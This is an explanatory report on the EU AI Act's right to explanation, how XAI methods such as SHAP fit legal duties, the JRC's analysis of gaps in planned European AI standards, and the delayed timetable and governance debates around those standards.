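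Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* when a deployer must explain a decision to a person affected by it. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a system that is high-risk under Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or a similarly significant impact, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it, and *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision making* reproduces a clause that also allows exceptions under EU or national law.

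Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which matters for the clinical software that Panigutti studied. If a diagnostic tool is high-risk only as a medical device under Annex I, Article 86 gives the patient no right to an explanation. A patient whom a hospital ranks with an emergency triage system may have that right, because Annex III lists that use.

The right does apply to exam proctoring. A student who fails because of an alert could ask the university for an explanation, but not the company that made the software. If an invigilator reviewed the recording and an exam board then decided, the university could explain without XAI that the software flagged two moments, the invigilator saw a phone, and the board annulled the exam. If the university failed everyone whose score from the software exceeded a threshold, that score would be the main element of the decision.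 It's hard to see how an explanation could be meaningful without covering what produced the score.

The 2023 conclusion therefore still holds as a reading of the text, because Article 86 does not name a technique or ban any model. But in practice Article 86 weakens the conclusion for deployers who let a black-box system make decisions. They must give an explanation and may be unable to, because Article 13 only requires the provider to describe whatever capabilities for explanation the system has. A careful deployer would have to ask for those capabilities before buying the system.

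It is uncertain how often this will matter. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, Article 86 may have limited practical effect beside the equivalent right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Günther and colleagues note that the GDPR already requires some form of explanation for solely automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with that duty in a 2025 case involving the company Dun & Bradstreet. Because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, it should add most where a person takes the decision with a system's help. Those are also the cases where the deployer can most easily explain a decision without XAI.

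### Matching XAI methods to legal duties

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which XAI methods fit which duties under the Act, for companies that choose to use XAI. They scored ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness to the model, stability and brevity. A legal expert on the team then judged how strongly each part of the Act calls for each property. Mandatory properties get a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5.

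SHAP, which came out on top for all the provisions they examined, shows how the calculation works. SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features of the case. For Article 86, it scores 5 out of 5 on both of the faithfulness properties required, 4 out of 5 on both robustness properties and 3 out of 5 on brevity. Its total is the average of the three categories:

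(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8

Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the ranking of methods didn't change. But the ranking also depends on the method scores, which matter at least as much and are judgements. ChatGPT first estimated these scores, and the three researchers then revised every one using the literature. They say the totals don't prove compliance.

The top marks for SHAP's faithfulness are especially doubtful. Günther and colleagues explain that a SHAP value shows how the prediction depends on a feature only if the model is additive, meaning that it sums separate contributions from each feature. Otherwise the value for one feature also depends on the others. Suppose a model predicts a heart attack (1) for patients who are both old and have angina, and no heart attack (0) for everyone else. Half of all patients are old and half have angina, independently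 of each other. For an old patient with angina, SHAP gives age a value of 0.375, but if the patient were young, the prediction would drop by 1. For an old patient without angina, age gets 0.125, although being young would change nothing. Both values are correct by SHAP's definition, but a doctor would be wrong to read either as the effect of age.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that nobody can deduce anything tangible from current local post-hoc explanations unless the developer states that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar cases. This makes such explanations hard to justify for high-risk uses under the Act. Doctor XAI also produces explanations of this kind.

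Günther and colleagues propose that each explanation come with a card telling readers what they may conclude from it. They describe a 32-year-old whose bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that a balance above $14,000 would also be fine, but both assumptions can be false if the bank's model is complicated.

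A card would give the range within which the advice holds. In an example based on German credit data, the advice to the applicant is to save 100 marks. Saving more is also fine, but opening a checking account would invalidate the advice, and a new job might. For SHAP, the card shows the range of actual changes in the prediction when one feature changes among similar patients. If that range is too wide, the doctor can see that the SHAP plot does not help explain the prediction.

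Günther and colleagues think that providers could use such cards to help meet Article 13, and that deployers could base their Article 86 explanations on them. They have not yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstandings. This matters because a card gives people more to read, and health workers in Panigutti's experiment had trouble with a much simpler display.

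## What did the JRC find missing from the planned AI standards?

A standard could require the maker of an AI system to test whether the system's explanations, or any other oversight measures, help the people who supervise it. In May 2023, the Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act. The same month, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) examined in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* whether the standards JTC 21 was already considering would be enough. Panigutti is the third of the report's eight authors.

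Soler Garrido and colleagues compared the standards on the committee's roadmap with each requirement in the legal text. Many of these standards came from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, which write AI standards through a joint committee. Where the roadmap left a gap, they pointed to other existing standards or suggested additions to the scope of future European ones. That January, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) had published a similar analysis of standards from the engineering association IEEE in *AI Watch*, to which Panigutti also contributed.

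The main finding was that the international standards partly covered the Act's requirements, and that JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps. But the JRC was comparing a work plan with a law that Parliament and the Council had not yet finished, so it couldn't show whether the eventual standards would be any good.

### Whose risks does a standard manage?

The most important gap concerned the purpose of the international standards. In 2024, the JRC's brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* cited the 2023 report for the point that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. The Act, however, is supposed to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Three of the brief's seven authors also co-wrote the 2023 report, but Panigutti was not one of the seven.

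ISO/IEC 23894, for example, offers guidance on how organisations that develop or use AI can manage the risks related to it, according to StandICT.eu's *Information technology* page. Suppose a company sells exam proctoring software that wrongly flags one student in 200. Over 100,000 exams, that is 500 false alerts. If 20 universities complain and one cancels its contract, the company may reasonably class this as a minor business risk, but a student who loses a degree because of a false alert would not see it as minor. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* quotes the Act's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The company and the student can agree on the probability and still disagree about the risk, because the harm falls on different people.

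ISO/IEC 42001 is also unsuitable for this purpose because it sets out a system for managing AI within an organisation. A company could have clear responsibilities and regular reviews but still approve a product that works badly for students with a tremor. To judge whether that product is safe, an assessor has to examine it and its test results. In its brief, the JRC therefore asks for standards that cover each AI system from its conception to its use and later updates.

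Another obstacle is that documents like ISO/IEC 23894 contain only guidance. They can't give a presumption of conformity because they have no requirements for a system to meet.

JTC 21 moved in the direction the JRC analysis favoured. In September 2024, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported that the committee had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context". The JRC's work may have contributed to this decision, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

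### The gaps in each area

The 2024 brief is a better guide than the 2023 report to what the law now requires, because it is based on the adopted Act. The table below summarises what the JRC wanted in each of the ten areas. Most of the standards' names come from *AI Act and Standardization*, a list published in July 2026 by Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal. "EN" marks a finished European standard and "prEN" a draft.

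| Area | Related international work | What the Act still needs | JTC 21 document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | ISO/IEC 23894 | A focus on harm to people, and tests showing that safeguards work | prEN 18228 |
| Data | ISO/IEC 5259 series | Ways to check that data are representative, correct and complete | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 on bias |
| Logging | ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | A minimum set of items to record, and criteria for choosing the rest | prEN 18229-1 |
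| Transparency | ISO/IEC 12792 | Rules for the content and structure of the information | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | Rules for choosing oversight measures and testing them | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | ISO/IEC 4213 and 23282 (drafts) | Evidence that the chosen metrics and thresholds suit the system | prEN 18281, for computer vision |
| Robustness | ISO/IEC 24029 series | Conditions for testing how a system copes with faults and errors | No general draft on the list |
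| Cybersecurity | ISO/IEC 27000 family | Protection against attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management | ISO/IEC 42001 | A focus on the product and on the risks the Act addresses | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | ISO CASCO toolbox | Procedures adapted to AI, and criteria for assessors' competence | prEN 18285 |

JTC 21 can build directly on international work for logging. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, explains in *AI regulation, standards and reality* that ISO/IEC 24970 is to provide the technical foundation and prEN 18229-1 the link to the Act. This division works when engineers everywhere want roughly the same thing, such as a reliable record of what a system did and when. It is harder to apply to risk management because the international and European documents start from different ideas of what needs protecting.

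It seems less clear whether a general standard will cover accuracy and robustness. An older Portail Qualité sheet listed both under a part of prEN 18229, but the three parts on the July 2026 list cover logging, transparency and human oversight. That list includes only about half of the committee's 35 unfinished documents, so one for either topic may be among the rest.

The JRC expects a standard to make providers choose suitable metrics and justify them, but not to fix an accuracy threshold for every system. The FairLens experiment shows why the choice of metrics matters, since a bias detected with the disparity score barely affected standard accuracy scores. A provider allowed to report only overall accuracy would miss a problem like that.

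### Transparency: from a list of topics to a duty

ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is a taxonomy of information about AI systems. A document with apparently the same scope, on iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* page, defines information elements that help people identify and address the need for transparency. The taxonomy gives companies and their customers a common vocabulary, and the JRC thought it could be a solid foundation if it adequately covered risks to individuals and society.

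A taxonomy doesn't require anyone to disclose information. The maker of the proctoring software might learn from it that performance is a relevant topic, then publish a single accuracy figure for all students. Article 13 requires more, including performance for specific groups when appropriate. A standard that supports Article 13 would have to specify when a provider must give separate figures for groups such as students with disabilities, and how to check that an invigilator can understand them. The JRC authors wanted requirements that make the information comprehensive, meaningful, accessible and understandable for its audience. JTC 21 is drafting prEN 18229-2 on this subject.

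Explainability is not one of the ten requested areas. ISO and IEC have a separate specification on it, ISO/IEC TS 6254, which covers objectives and approaches for explaining machine learning models. The JRC brief discusses explanation as part of transparency and human oversight. Transparency information should help deployers understand a system's outputs, and technical measures that clarify its decisions are one option for human oversight, alongside better interfaces and training. This is consistent with Panigutti and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that the Act doesn't prescribe XAI.

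Providers also lacked standards and guidelines for writing the risk documentation the Act requires, which is partly why Golpayegani and colleagues proposed AI Cards. The machine-readable version uses Semantic Web technology, which gives each item a defined meaning and records how it relates to other items. For example, a card could link the risk of a false cheating alert to the students it affects and to the safeguard of having an invigilator watch the recording. A program could then find risks that have no safeguard, or show an auditor what changed after an update, but it couldn't check whether the invigilator watches the recording. AI Cards are a research proposal, so using one gives a provider no presumption of conformity.

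### Human oversight: from guidance to a test

ISO/IEC 42105 will offer guidance on how people can control and monitor AI systems. According to Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 42105* page, it applies to every type of organisation and throughout a system's life. The guidance could help a provider think of oversight measures, but the provider would still be free to choose a weak one.

The JRC authors wanted a standard to specify how providers select oversight measures, put them in place and test whether they reduce risk, "involving natural persons as required". Involving people in the tests could make a large difference, because some measures depend on the person as well as the software. A provider can easily check whether a stop button halts the system, but can only find out whether an invigilator notices a false alert by testing people.

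Suppose a company gives invigilators 100 flagged recordings, 40 of which show no cheating. Without an explanation, the invigilators dismiss 20 of the 40 false alerts and uphold 55 of the 60 correct ones. If they dismiss 32 and still uphold 55 with an explanation, it has improved oversight. If they dismiss only 12 and uphold 59, the explanation has mostly made them more willing to agree with the software. Unlike Panigutti's 2022 experiment, a test under the standard would therefore need to include wrong outputs.

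JTC 21's draft on oversight is prEN 18229-3. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, it covers requirements as well as terminology and guidance, and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. That makes it the right kind of document to fill the gap. How much it improves oversight will depend on whether the final text requires evidence from tests like the one above or only a description of the interface.

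### One standard in force

JTC 21 has been slow to produce the standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, gives the original deadline as April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. The JRC authors had blamed the earlier delays on difficulty agreeing on which new standards to write and what they should cover.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure. Normally, national members comment on a draft during a stage called the Enquiry and later hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a positive Enquiry result can skip the vote, and that JTC 21 will address comments in the next version. The two bodies say that this is exceptional and temporary, and that the Enquiry remains open to all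 national members and stakeholders. The procedure saves time, but a flaw found during the Enquiry could stay in the first published version.

The first requested standard to be completed was EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. A week later, it was still the only requested standard that had been cited, and the rest were under development. JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July, but these included technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

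EN 18286 is about how a provider organises its work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it gives requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system, which Article 17 of the Act requires. A European standard was necessary because the international one, ISO/IEC 42001, was not fully aligned with the Act. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office said this in May 2024.

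The standard therefore fills one of the gaps, but following it doesn't show whether a particular product is safe. A proctoring company that follows it still needs other evidence that invigilators can oversee the software, because prEN 18229-3 is still a draft.

### The Digital Omnibus moves the dates

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have applied from August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 to the regulated products in Annex I. The JRC authors wanted the standards published well before the first date, so that companies had time to prepare. When it became clear that this wouldn't happen, the Commission proposed changing the timetable in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Companies would have to apply the high-risk rules only once the necessary standards and support tools were in place, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness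 Newsletter* (2025).

The adopted version sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, a delay of a year. The Council gave its final approval in late June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law cites the missing standards as one reason for the delay.

Because the dates are fixed, slow standards bodies can't postpone the law indefinitely, but the duties will start even if the standards aren't ready. As of early December 2026, proctoring companies have a year left to prepare and no finished European standard on transparency or oversight to follow.

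Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus only bought time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object instead to weaker protection for workers. They focus on machinery, which the Omnibus exempted from direct application of the high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the EU's machinery law.

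They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker, with no record that would show why. In the meantime, the manufacturer could follow the AI Act's standards voluntarily, including the one on logging. Ståhl and Romani reply that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. This is a strong point, since a manufacturer can ignore a voluntary logging standard without breaking any rule.

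### Should standards bodies make decisions about rights?

Critics also question who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns on corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's handling of AI standards, raising concerns about how transparent and inclusive the process is. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the standards' development more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

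The Commission's standardisation request already calls for measures to help small companies and civil society take part. The standards bodies also hold public consultations, which CEN-CENELEC's *Standards in support of AI Act* describes as open to all interested parties through the national standards organisations. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

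These replies show that outsiders can get in, but a charity with two policy staff may not be able to spend years in technical meetings. To learn more about its membership, JTC 21 surveyed participants on inclusiveness in spring 2025. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered. That is a good response rate, but the survey covered only people who already take part, so it can't show who stayed away or why.

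Better representation might not resolve the deeper objection that some of the decisions aren't technical. Engineers can define false alerts and work out how to count them, but they have no special expertise in how many false accusations of cheating a university may accept to catch one more cheat. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has published a discussion paper on whether relying on standards leaves a gap in the protection of fundamental rights, and whether civil society could help fill it.

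The JRC approach partly avoids this problem, because standards would set out how providers choose safeguards and thresholds without dictating the choice for every system. JTC 21 then doesn't have to decide how many false accusations are acceptable, but the company selling the software does, at least at first. The standard could require the company to record its reasons, test the effect on different groups of students and consult some students before choosing. Without requirements like these, an assessor could confirm that the company had followed every step and still have no basis for objecting to the threshold it chose.
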